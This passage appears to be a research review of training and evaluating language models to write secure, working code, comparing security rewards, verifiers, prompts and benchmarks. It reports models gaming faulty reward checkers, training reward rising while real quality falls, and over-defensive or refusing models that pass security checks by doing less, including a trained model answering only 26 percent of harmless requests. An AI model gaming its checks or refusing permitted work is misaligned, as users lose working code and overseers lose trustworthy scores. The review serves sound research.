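4. A verifier examines the record. It looks for crashes caused by memory errors, then applies 21 fixed rules, each describing the visible result of one kind of attack. A language model judges any case that the rules leave open.

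A script could pass the `UNION SELECT` text to the shop's price function as the higher amount. The SQL injection rule would then report a violation in the injectable version but not in the sound one.

Judging one recorded run of a program is easier than working out from its source code everything it might do. Le and colleagues tested this on CWEval inputs whose correct verdicts they already knew.

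| Checker | Violations caught | Safe cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON's crash check and 21 rules | 97.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 reading the record of the run | 99.8% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.2 reading the source code | 72.0% | 50.4% |
| CodeQL reading the source code | 33.6% | 18.0% |

The benchmark supplied the inputs here, so the table measures how well each checker recognises a violation, not how often FALCON's attacker would find one. That rate depends on which model is the attacker. When GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B attacked the same model's code, with five to ten scripts requested per function, GPT-5.4 produced an apparently successful attack on 36 percent of the CWEval tasks and GPT-OSS-20B on 17 percent.

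For training, Le and colleagues used a version that needed less compute. Qwen3-8B, a smaller attacker than either of those, read the untrained model's answers and wrote one fixed set of scripts for each task, because writing new scripts at every step would have taken too much compute. They also left out the language-model judge. A program scores 0 for security if the crash check or one of the rules finds a violation, and 1 otherwise, even if no valid script ran.

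An empty function therefore gets the full security reward, as it does under REAL, and only the unit tests count against it. Both methods use the same reward formula, so any advantage FALCON has must come from better information about which programs are insecure.

### Six security rewards compared

Le and colleagues compared FALCON with REAL's analyzer and with SecCodePRM, a model that scores code for security block by block. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026, *SecCodePRM*) trained this 7-billion-parameter model on vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. They split each function into blocks, labelled a block vulnerable if the repair had changed it, and taught the model to predict the labels. They combine the block scores into a verdict, giving the riskiest blocks the most weight.

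They left out two collections of training data in which the vulnerable examples were about three times as long as the secure ones, because the model could have learned to judge code by its length. Used as a reward, it would then have favoured short programs regardless of what they did.

Yu and colleagues used SecCodePRM to detect vulnerabilities and to choose among finished answers, but not as a training reward. For each CWEval task, they chose one of 20 answers from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Choosing with SecCodePRM gave a joint rate of 42.9 percent and a pass rate of 59.7 percent, compared with 32.7 and 56.8 percent when they used the model's own probabilities. They concluded that SecCodePRM improves security without the usual loss of usefulness.

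The joint rates on Le and colleagues' 164 unseen tasks, in percent, were:

| Security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.46 | 54.50 |
| REAL's analyzer | 38.75 | 57.13 |
| REAL's analyzer and SecCodePRM | 38.01 | 56.89 |
| FALCON | 49.27 | 68.70 |
| FALCON and REAL's analyzer | 57.25 | 70.87 |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95 | 77.26 |

Le and colleagues don't label each combined score, so the last two rows are based on the assumption that the scores are in the same order as the settings.

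All six settings raised their own training reward, so all six would have looked successful from the training curves alone. On the unseen tasks, FALCON led to about 17 more secure, working programs out of 164 than REAL's analyzer at the smaller size and 19 more at the larger. The scores for REAL's analyzer are lower than the 60 and 62 percent that Yao and colleagues measured with their own detector. The different grader is probably part of the reason, but Yao and colleagues also used PPO instead of GRPO.

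SecCodePRM came last at both sizes, although it did well at choosing among answers. A checker that picks from 20 answers can select only programs that the unmodified model already writes. Training moves the model toward whatever scores well, which can include new programs that the checker misjudges. SecCodePRM's accuracy also varied before any training, from 97 percent on one set of C and C++ functions to 72 percent on another test.

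Each combined setting averages two security scores. Adding REAL's analyzer to FALCON helped more than adding SecCodePRM at 3 billion parameters, but less at 7 billion. Averaging the analyzer with SecCodePRM did no better than the analyzer alone, so the gain doesn't come simply from averaging two scores. The analyzer may catch weaknesses that the fixed attack scripts miss, while the scripts may correct some of the analyzer's errors.

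### More reward, worse code

When the 3-billion-parameter model was trained with REAL's analyzer or SecCodePRM alone, its joint rate on unseen tasks eventually fell while its training reward kept rising. Le and colleagues connect this to reward overoptimization, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in a simulation of training on human preferences (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022).

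Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 comparisons that the large one had labelled, then trained a language model to please a small one. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, they fitted this curve:

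```
gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)
```

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero where log d = α/β, so the whole gain is gone once *d* is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Reward models that were larger or trained on more data gave higher gold rewards.

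Gao and colleagues found that limiting how far the model could move had much the same effect as stopping early, and didn't improve the best gold reward at a given distance. Le and colleagues found that models trained with FALCON stayed closer to the original model than the others did. That fits the curve, but it doesn't show that the shorter distance caused the better results.

The pattern at 3 billion parameters looks like Gao and colleagues' curve, but ordinary overfitting could also contribute. The models saw the same 655 tasks 50 times, and a model that memorises those tasks will raise its training reward without improving on new ones. The FALCON runs used the same tasks, functional reward and number of passes but held up better, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

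At 7 billion parameters, a smaller share of the reward gains transferred with the analyzer and SecCodePRM than with FALCON, but Le and colleagues report no clear decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization more strictly, as the stage at which a higher training reward lowers true performance, so only the declines at 3 billion parameters count as overoptimization.

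Stopping the weaker runs before they declined might have helped, but choosing when to stop requires a trustworthy test. If researchers use the held-out tests to choose, their results are no longer an independent grade. Le and colleagues also don't say whether their joint rates come from the end of training or from the best point during training, which matters most for the two runs that declined.

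Similar failures have occurred outside security. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty reward checks. In one, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics with a step-by-step scoring model as its only reward, and its accuracy on school-level problems fell from 71 to 31 percent. Gupta and Joshi recommend always reporting an independent score beside the training reward, as Le and colleagues did.

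### What false alarms teach a model

Le and colleagues give FALCON's training reward the benefit of the doubt because false alarms would repeatedly punish correct code and push the model toward over-defensive programs that do less. The reward formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a task requires running another program, and an analyzer flags every such call, including safe ones. With equal weights, the options are:

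| Program | Security score | Tests passed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and safe, but wrongly flagged | 0 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Refuses most requests, not flagged | 1 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Refuses nearly everything, not flagged | 1 | 10% | 0.55 |

Training on these rewards consistently moves the model away from the correct program because the analyzer makes the same mistake every time.

A missed vulnerability mainly threatens security, whereas a false alarm mainly threatens function. If no attack exposes the flaw, a working but insecure program earns 1, the same as a working and secure one, so the reward gives no incentive to break the program or to repair it. For that task, the model is in effect rewarded just for passing tests, and in Yao and colleagues' experiments that kind of reward nearly eliminated secure database code.

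Averaging two security checks reduces the harm from a false alarm. If only one check wrongly flags the correct program, that program earns 0.75, so the version that passes half the tests no longer beats it. This may be part of why FALCON and REAL's analyzer work well together. But averaging the analyzer with SecCodePRM softens penalties in the same way and brought no gain, so softer penalties are not enough when both checks are unreliable.

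Research on arithmetic gives some reason to doubt Le and colleagues' preference for misses over false alarms. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models with deliberately faulty checkers. One checker rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format, the equivalent of raising false alarms in security. The models dropped the format and reached nearly the same final score, only later. Another checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the equivalent of missing vulnerabilities. The models learned to write Python-like code with arbitrary numbers as results, and almost none of their answers were correct.

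Changing the format in arithmetic leaves the answer the same, but a programmer can't always avoid a flagged operation without giving up something the task requires. Unlike the arithmetic models, code models trained with REAL's method also had unit tests in the other half of the reward, so a program that slips past the security check still has to work to earn full marks.

A checker's random mistakes seem to matter less than consistent ones. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified version of GRPO with a single pass-or-fail reward. They found that the direction of learning depends on the share of good answers the checker accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. If this difference is above zero, random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. Their experiments on Python tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model matched the predicted point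 at which learning turns into unlearning.

By that measure, using the CWEval figures above, FALCON's rules score 0.95, GPT-5.2 reading source code 0.22 and CodeQL 0.16. All three scores are above zero, so each grader should eventually train a good model if its mistakes are random. The declines at 3 billion parameters suggest instead that the analyzer and SecCodePRM made consistent mistakes, which the models learned to exploit or avoid.

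Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that random grading errors caused small losses in coding tasks. Reversing every test result for a randomly chosen 20 percent of answer groups lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score by less than one percentage point. But replacing the tests with a 4-billion-parameter model that predicted their results cut the best score from 0.90 to 0.70. Plesner and colleagues caution that their data can't establish whether false acceptances or false rejections are worse in general, and Gupta and Joshi list this as an open disagreement.

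Le and colleagues didn't test their choice to score doubtful cases 1 either. Testing it would take a second FALCON run with the same attack scripts and those cases scored 0. They report only joint rates for the training runs, not separate pass rates, so readers can't tell whether FALCON's models broke fewer programs or wrote more secure ones.

### The same signals without training

Le and colleagues also compared security signals in a repair loop, where the model's weights don't change. GPT-5.4 mini wrote a program for each of CWEval's 119 tasks, then revised it over five rounds of feedback. The benchmark's tests stayed hidden until grading. For each signal, the table shows the percentage-point change in the share of programs counted as secure under that signal, next to the result on the hidden tests. The program counts are calculated from the published rates for each programming language.

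| Source of feedback | Secure by its own measure | Joint rate on hidden tests | Secure, working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 | 73 → 103 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 | 73 → 81 |
| Language model judging the source code | +16.0 | 0 | 72 → 72 |
| Attacker that also writes the expected outputs | +11.8 | −1.7 | 73 → 71 |

The two middle columns measure slightly different things, because a program can become secure without working. Some of the language-model judge's 16 points may therefore be real security gains in programs that failed their functional tests, which would not have given a developer more usable programs.

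The judge's net change of zero also combines a gain of six secure, working Python programs with a loss of four in C++ and two in Go. A judge that often flags safe code could cause such losses by making the model rewrite correct programs. In the last row, the attacker has to predict what a correct program would output, and if the prediction is wrong, the coding model may change good code to match it. Both results fit Le and colleagues' argument about false alarms, though there is no breakdown of how many of the lost programs stopped working and how many became insecure.

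In this experiment, CodeQL's own measure rose by less than the joint rate did, so acting on its warnings improved the code. Five rounds of repair also optimize against a checker much less than hundreds of training steps do, and this loop used FALCON's full verifier, including the language-model judge that the training runs left out.

### How far the comparison reaches

The hidden tests are independent of every reward, but they resemble FALCON more than they resemble the other methods. Both the tests and FALCON run programs on hostile input, while REAL's analyzer and SecCodePRM examine source code and may flag real weaknesses that the tests never trigger. REAL's evaluation had the opposite bias because REAL's own detector graded the programs. Inspecting programs from all six settings by hand would be a fairer check than either evaluation.

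Another weakness is that the attack scripts are fixed. Qwen3-8B wrote them after reading the untrained model's answers, so they target the mistakes that model made. As training changes its code, the model may make new mistakes that no script attacks, or learn defences that work only against the inputs it has seen. Le and colleagues acknowledge the second risk and suggest writing new scripts during training. The gains on unseen tasks show that the models learned more than a defence against particular scripts, but they don't show how much less secure the code might be against a new attacker.

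All the training tasks are in Python, and both models are from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi found Qwen models in 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed. They also report that a Llama model collapsed at a level of random reward error that a Qwen model of similar size tolerated. The six rewards could therefore rank differently with another model family, or with much larger models.

Le and colleagues designed FALCON, chose the comparison and ran all the experiments. No independent group appears to have published a replication of the training runs. The nearest related work is *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of repair that ran its hidden functional and security tests only once, after the model had finished. With feedback from security tests, the model repaired some of the failed programs, but no single form of feedback was best in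 every setting. The study didn't use FALCON or train a model, so it supports running programs as a source of feedback but doesn't confirm the joint rates in Le and colleagues' training runs.

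## How the gap behaves without a security reward

Most of the training runs so far rewarded the model for security, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from the reward and how much from the difficulty of writing secure code. Finished models that researchers haven't trained with a security reward offer another way to study the gap, although the models' makers may have used one.

Each task in CWEval comes with a reference program that passes both the functional and the security tests, so the benchmark's tasks don't force a choice between security and function.

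### Three generations of models

In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 32 models from seven families. They took three successive releases from each family, along with a smaller, cheaper version where one existed. Google and OpenAI keep their models' weights private, while Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax let anyone download theirs. Each model wrote 100 programs for each CWEval task, or 380,800 in all, from prompts that didn't mention security.

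In every family, the newest flagship had a higher joint rate (func-sec@1) than the first, but none closed the gap between the pass rate (func@1) and the joint rate. This gap is the share of programs that worked but failed the security test, and among the newest flagships it ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google's models improved a great deal over three generations, but their gap hardly changed. The joint rates and the last row below are calculated from published figures.

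| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Joint rate | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Gap | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Working programs that are insecure | 45% | 30% |

The gap is the pass rate multiplied by the share of working programs that are insecure. That share fell by a third, but the number of working programs rose by about a third, so the gap changed little. Even so, a developer gets 66 usable programs from 100 attempts, up from 38. OpenAI's gap narrowed from 0.30 to 0.13 because its joint rate rose several times as much as its pass rate.

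*Smarter, but Not Safer*, an earlier study by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on the same tasks, and described the improvement in GPT and Claude as marginal and found no significant improvement in Llama. "Marginal" understates the improvement in GPT, since the study estimated that GPT-5.2's gap was 0.216 smaller than GPT-4 Turbo's when each model had ten attempts. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the gap narrowed significantly on at least one measure in every open-weight family, so Llama's result doesn't hold for open models in general.

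The smallest gap on these tasks comes from Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is in neither study. Its pass and joint rates in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* differ by 3.5 points, though that result is based on five answers per task instead of 100. CWEval is also older than most of these models, so some of them may have been trained on its tasks, which would make the progress look larger than it is.

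### Why working code stays insecure

Two weaknesses persisted in the code of almost every model that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested. In log injection (CWE-117), a visitor submits text containing a line break to forge a new entry in a program's log. In HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), the same trick adds lines to the header that a web server sends with a page. Removing line breaks from the text fixes both without breaking the program. GPT-5 did this in more than half of its working programs for the header tasks, so current models are capable of the fix.

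The programming language also matters a great deal. When a program had to check a signed login token, 73 percent of the working Go programs were insecure, against 4 percent of the Python ones. Python's library will not decode a token unless the programmer names the permitted algorithm. Python did worse when a program had to load stored data safely. In that case, 80 percent of the working Python programs were insecure, mostly because they used an unsafe loader that the prompt had already imported. The JavaScript loader is safe by default, and no working JavaScript program was insecure.

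Models seem to write the simplest code that works, whether or not it is safe. Similarly, when Yao and colleagues rewarded models only for passing tests, the models stopped using placeholders in database queries.

Newer models sometimes introduce a weakness by writing more ambitious code. When asked for a text search, earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain one. The newest flagships treated the user's search term as a regular expression, which lets an attacker submit a pattern that takes an extremely long time to match (CWE-400).

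### Asking for security

Patir and colleagues asked models and coding agents 6,382 questions about secure-coding rules and found that they understood the rules well but often failed to apply them. Telling such models to follow the rules should help.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7. The agent wrote one program for each of 59 Python tasks from the DualGauge benchmark. In a second run, the agent first received security requirements that a tool had selected for the task, such as validating outside input and keeping error messages generic. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

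| Result on 59 tasks | Task alone | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all security tests | 26 (44.1%) | 46 (78.0%) |
| Passes all functional tests | 25 (42.4%) | 20 (33.9%) |
| Passes both | 12 (20.3%) | 18 (30.5%) |
| Works but is insecure | 13 | 2 |
| Secure but doesn't work | 14 | 28 |

The requirements nearly eliminated working but insecure programs and doubled the number of secure ones that didn't work. As in the audits, this happened without any reward. The rise in the joint rate could be due to chance (p = 0.109). It also depends on Farinha's repair of the benchmark's software, which had stopped 22 of the programs in the second run from starting. Before the repair, 11 programs passed both checks.

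Of the 23 tasks that became secure, Farinha found that 17 failed at least one functional test. Seven failed because the program enforced a rule that the test didn't allow for, four because the test required a detail that the task never stated, four because of the test environment, and two because of ordinary bugs. But only nine tasks in the whole set went from working to broken, so many of the 17 must have failed without the requirements as well. Farinha wrote the security manual that the tool is based on, built the tool, and classified the failures alone.

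A second experiment used 28 tasks from BaxBench. FastAPI and Flask are Python toolkits for building web servers. The cells show how many programs worked, then how many both worked and resisted every attack.

| Run | Task alone | With requirements | Told which weaknesses the tests check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, single request, FastAPI | 26 / 17 | 21 / 18 | 27 / 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent, FastAPI | 23 / 16 | 18 / 15 | 22 / 20 |
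| Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent, Flask | 24 / 18 | 19 / 16 | 18 / 15 |

In every run, the requirements reduced the number of working programs by five and left the joint count about the same. Some of the failures are debatable. One program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test logged in with `pass1`. Another rejected a login request because it contained an extra field. A developer might welcome the first rule, but the second could lock out an existing app that sends the field.

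Naming the tested weaknesses did better in the two FastAPI runs, where the joint count rose by six and four with almost no change in function. It did worse with Flask. With 28 tasks and one program for each, these differences are weak evidence, but they are consistent with a short, relevant warning doing less damage than a long list of general rules.

Some requests conflict with security, such as an instruction to switch off certificate checks. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, gave eight models prompts of this kind, then repeated them with security guidance and a reworded request. Guidance turned vulnerable answers into secure ones only 12 percentage points more often than the reverse. In 19 percent of cases a secure answer became vulnerable, though some of these changes were probably due to chance, because the models wrote a fresh answer each time. Ma and colleagues ran no functional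 tests, so they couldn't measure how often the safer answers still did what the user wanted.

### Warnings that fit the task

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* looks more closely at what makes guidance harmful. The researchers gave five models a general instruction to write secure code, along with the CWE records that a simple search had matched to each CWEval task. They compared this with a plain prompt and with SecGent, their test-and-repair system, which also searches for relevant records more carefully. All figures are percentages.

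| Model | Pass rate: plain | CWE records | SecGent | Joint rate: plain | CWE records | SecGent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 70.9 | 71.3 | 80.2 | 49.9 | 67.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.1 | 73.9 | 85.7 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.4 | 67.4 | 75.5 | 48.6 | 52.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 76.5 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.7 | 89.6 | 92.8 | 81.2 | 86.6 | 92.1 |

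Averaged over the four open models, the records raised the secure rate from 54 to 70 percent and lowered the pass rate from 73.0 to 69.5 percent. Nearly all of the drop in pass rate came from the two Qwen models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved on both measures, so whether security guidance lowers the pass rate depends partly on the model that receives it.

One of the header tasks shows how the loss happens. With a plain prompt, all five of Qwen3-Coder-30B's programs stored the visitor's text unchecked. With the CWE records, the model blocked the attack but accepted only a single language code, so it rejected the valid setting `en-US, en; q=0.9`, and four of the five programs failed the functional test. With SecGent, it rejected only line breaks, and four of the five passed both tests.

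SecGent kept 291 repairs across the five models. Of these, 71 turned a failing program into one that passed both of CWEval's tests, and in 66 of those cases the original code didn't work. Another 11 repairs made a passing program fail, usually because SecGent had written an incorrect test.

The tests account for only part of the functionality that SecGent recovered after security guidance had reduced it. Without any repairs, Qwen3-Coder-30B already passed 75.6 percent of the functional tests under SecGent, against 65.4 percent with the simple search. The repairs added 1.4 points, and many of the repaired programs had failed to build. Most of the recovery probably came from better retrieval and a better prompt. SecGent's search put the right weakness among its top five results for 89.1 percent of tasks, compared with 47.1 percent for a direct search on the task description. SecGent's prompt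 also told the model to treat the weaknesses as possible concerns, not as reasons to change what the task required.

An agent that can run its own code doesn't escape the problem. The SecGent team gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, 48 of the tasks five times each. One prompt asked it to check that the code worked, and the other asked for code that was both functional and secure. The published rates correspond to these counts:

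| Outcome, out of 240 programs | Asked for working code | Asked for working and secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 208 | 211 |
| Works but is insecure | 18 | 2 |
| Secure but doesn't work | 1 | 8 |
| Neither | 13 | 19 |

The security prompt reduced the number of working but insecure programs by 16 but increased the number of usable ones by only three. However, *SecureForge* (2026) describes an automatic search for better system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each request. On leading models, the resulting prompts significantly improved both unit-test success and security, and cut vulnerabilities by up to 48 percent.

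### Agents in existing projects

The gap is much wider when an agent has to change a real project. Le and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the 186 Python tasks in SusVibes with three harnesses, the software that turns a model into an agent. SusVibes tests functionality and security separately, and a solution passes if its failures stay within an allowance set for each task.

| Harness | Functional acceptance | Security acceptance |
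|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 93.01% (173 tasks) | 28.49% (53) |
| Claude Code | 59.14% (110) | 14.52% (27) |
| SWE-agent | 54.30% (101) | 17.74% (33) |

With OpenCode, at least 120 of the 173 accepted working solutions fell short on security. Switching from SWE-agent to OpenCode with the same model added 72 working solutions and 20 secure ones, so the gap grew even though the agent didn't give up security to get the code working. Many of the rejected solutions came fairly close. GPT-5.4's solutions passed 77.55 percent of the individual security tests on average across the three harnesses, so its rejected solutions passed at least 70 percent on average.

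Feedback from attacks also improved both figures. When Le and colleagues added FALCON to OpenCode, functional acceptance rose to 93.55 percent and security acceptance to 32.80 percent.

### What laboratories disclose

None of these comparisons shows whether the models' makers rewarded secure code in training. The system cards that AI companies publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks don't settle this either. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls it a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic attributes any skill at such tasks to general ability "rather than targeted training". Both statements concern skills such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so a company could truthfully make them and still reward its models for using placeholders in database queries.

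A model can get much better at hacking while barely improving at writing secure code. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn't a Uniformly Safer Model* reports that 70 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs were secure, compared with 68 percent of GPT-5.5's. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5 percent on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, up from 47.9 percent for GPT-5.5. Veracode, which sells code-security tools, says it doesn't know why the share of secure programs rose by 15 points in Python and not at all in some other languages.

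Release documents from other companies are no more informative. Cannavale and colleagues found that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.2 reported mainly functional benchmarks for coding, and that Meta's Llama 4 model card described safeguards against large cyberattacks but no systematic test of code security. The leading laboratories therefore don't appear to have disclosed whether or how they use security rewards.

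The trend across generations is limited evidence of cause. OpenAI's gap may have narrowed because of a security reward, cleaner training data, longer reasoning before answering, or greater general skill, and each new release changed several of these at once. Comparisons of prompts are better controlled because they vary only the instructions, but neither they nor the audits can show what a security reward would do in training. Testing that would require training two models that differ only in the security reward, and few companies could afford to do so at the scale of GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

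## What a fair report has to state

Other groups have used SafeCoder and ProSec, two of the fine-tuning methods described earlier, as baselines and reached different conclusions about them. Wu and colleagues compared both with SecCoderX and found that they lower ESR by 14 to 54 percent. Liu and colleagues compared both with PurpCode and concluded that ProSec does not reduce usefulness. Yao and colleagues compared SafeCoder with REAL and found that SafeCoder raised the joint rate on one set of tasks but lowered it on another. All scores below are percentages.

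| Method | Compared with | Model | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProSec | SecCoderX | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HumanEval+, pass rate | 79.9 | 59.5 |
| ProSec | PurpCode | Qwen2.5-14B | HumanEval+, pass rate | 79.9 | 82.3 |
| ProSec | SecCoderX | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CWEval, ESR | 32.9 | 25.0 |
| ProSec | PurpCode | Qwen2.5-14B | CWEval (Python), joint rate | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| SafeCoder | SecCoderX | CodeLlama-7B | HumanEval+, pass rate | 26.0 | 34.9 |
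| SafeCoder | PurpCode | Qwen2.5-14B | HumanEval+, pass rate | 79.9 | 48.8 |
| SafeCoder | REAL | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SecCodePLT+, joint rate | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| SafeCoder | REAL | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SafeSQL, joint rate | 58.8 | 43.5 |

### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement about ProSec comes from how each group obtained the baseline. ProSec trains a model on repairs of its own vulnerable answers. Its developers released no version for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so Wu and colleagues trained one themselves on data the developers had made for CodeLlama. That model lost 20 points on HumanEval+, while CodeLlama with ProSec, which they didn't have to retrain, lost none. ProSec's first author helped Liu and colleagues set up their version.

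Retraining can't explain the whole conflict, because the models that Wu and colleagues didn't mark as retrained lost more ESR. CodeLlama lost 42 percent and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 54 percent, compared with 37 percent for the retrained model.

The prompt may also matter. Liu and colleagues gave the models they compared a system prompt with general safety guidelines, while Wu and colleagues mention no such prompt in describing their evaluation. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) added a one-sentence request for secure code to all 450 tasks and reran four coding agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, two other models gained about 16 points each, and the fourth gained one point. The benchmark, LSCBench, has the same first author as SecCoderX.

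A fair report also has to state the size of the test. In Liu and colleagues' results, ProSec improves on CWEval from 12 to 14 programs out of 25, a change too small to be conclusive.

The two groups agree more about SafeCoder than the table suggests. Wu and colleagues also found that SafeCoder damaged Qwen models, cutting the 7-billion-parameter model's HumanEval+ score from 79.9 to 62.1 percent. Only CodeLlama improved. SafeCoder mixes its security examples with ordinary coding instructions, which may help a weak model but overwrite better training in a strong one.

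The mixed results with REAL have a simpler explanation. These are Yao and colleagues' SafeSQL scores, converted into programs out of 85:

| Model | Working | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 35 → 29 | 46 → 75 | 17 → 28 |
| 3B | 51 → 41 | 39 → 74 | 23 → 38 |
| 7B | 55 → 40 | 75 → 76 | 50 → 37 |

SafeCoder reduced the number of working programs at every model size. The two smaller models had written so many insecure queries that the security gain outweighed this loss. The largest model already wrote 75 secure programs, so it lost working programs and gained almost no security. Someone who tested only the 3-billion-parameter model would recommend SafeCoder for database code, while someone who tested only the 7-billion-parameter model would advise against it.

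The choice of security check can also reverse a result. Wu and colleagues tested SafeCoder and ProSec on three models each, and in all six cases the secure rate rose on CyberSecEval and fell on CWEval. CyberSecEval's standard checker only matches patterns in the source code, whereas broken code often fails CWEval's security tests. SecCoderX raised the secure rate on both benchmarks for all three models, which is better evidence for it than the average of the two rates.

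Some of the CWEval figures also seem to leave out programs. The secure rate of ProSec's 3-billion-parameter model is 14.56 percent, which matches 15 programs out of 103 but no whole number out of CWEval's 119. Most likely, 16 programs produced no result and were left out of the count. If they had been counted as failures, the rate would have been 12.6 percent.

### Function measured on the wrong tasks

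Wu and colleagues' results for SafeCoder with CodeLlama show why a separate functional benchmark can mislead:

| Measure | Untrained | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, HumanEval+ | 26.0 | 34.9 |
| Pass rate, MBPP+ | 37.6 | 47.4 |
| Secure rate, security tasks | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| Functionality, security tasks | 39.4 | 30.9 |
| ESR, security tasks | 20.0 | 17.2 |

SafeCoder made CodeLlama worse at the tasks where security matters, as the last two rows show. The first three rows alone would suggest that it made the model both safer and better at coding. General coding problems rarely involve a database, a file path or a command, so a model that has learned to avoid such operations loses little on them.

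PromSec's original evaluation did not use general coding benchmarks. Tessa and colleagues note that its developers instead judged functional correctness by comparing program structure and by fuzzing, which means running the programs on many generated inputs. Its published scores are therefore not comparable with those of SVEN and SafeCoder.

High security scores can also come from refusals. In Liu and colleagues' tests, SafeCoder training raised a model's secure rate on CodeLMSec from 39.6 to 97.9 percent, almost as high as PurpCode's 98.4. But the trained model answered only 26 percent of a set of harmless requests that sound like cyberattacks, down from 90 percent before training. On CWEval, which requires working code, it wrote 5 secure, working programs, down from 12.

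### When a language model grades the function

Wu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade functionality on CyberSecEval. Otherwise, they would have left functionality unmeasured on half of their security evaluation, which would have been worse. They cite research in which strong models agreed closely with human graders. Cost is also a smaller obstacle in evaluation than in training, because a finished model needs grading only once, while their training run generated up to 1.2 million programs (24,000 prompts, ten answers each, five passes).

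They defend the judge in two ways. One is that the same judge and instructions graded every method, so comparisons should hold even if the absolute scores are off. This is true only if the judge makes the same mistakes about each method's code. If a share *p* of programs work, and the judge wrongly accepts a share *e* of the broken ones and wrongly rejects a share *r* of the working ones, then:

```
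measured score = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × e
```

When *e* and *r* are the same for two methods, the judge only shrinks the difference between them. If both rates are 10 percent, a real loss of 10 points is measured as 8. When *e* differs, the judge can create a difference between equally good methods. For example, half of each method's programs might work, and the judge might accept all of those. If it also accepts 10 percent of one method's broken programs and 30 percent of the other's, the methods score 55 and 65. Security training could cause this by producing broken programs with input checks that lead the judge to accept them.

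Their other defence is that the judge ranks methods in nearly the same order as CWEval's unit tests do. Each model has four versions (untrained, ProSec, SafeCoder and SecCoderX), which makes 18 pairs across the three models. The judge and the tests order 16 of them the same way. The other two pairs are both for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. SafeCoder scored higher than ProSec with the judge (39.4 to 25.7) but lower on the tests (41.3 to 48.6), and SecCoderX scored above the untrained model with the judge but below it on the tests. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so either the judge or the tasks could be responsible for these differences.

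Wu and colleagues also checked 50 of the judge's grades by hand and report that the "vast majority" were right, but they don't give a number. Even if 45 of the 50 were right, the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 96 percent. It would have been better to run the same judge on the CWEval programs, which all have unit tests to compare against, and report how often the judge and the tests agreed for each method separately.

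Farinha found errors by a different judge, GPT-4o, which graded security from test results. In two tasks the code never ran, and the judge passed every security test after reading the source code. In two of its 371 security verdicts, the judge cited a label in a code comment as the reason for a pass.

### Tests that block the easy wins

The strongest alternative to a judge is a pair of test suites that give no security credit to broken code. Wu, Ge and colleagues built LSCBench from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each one, an agent has three separate tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions describe what the software should do without mentioning security.

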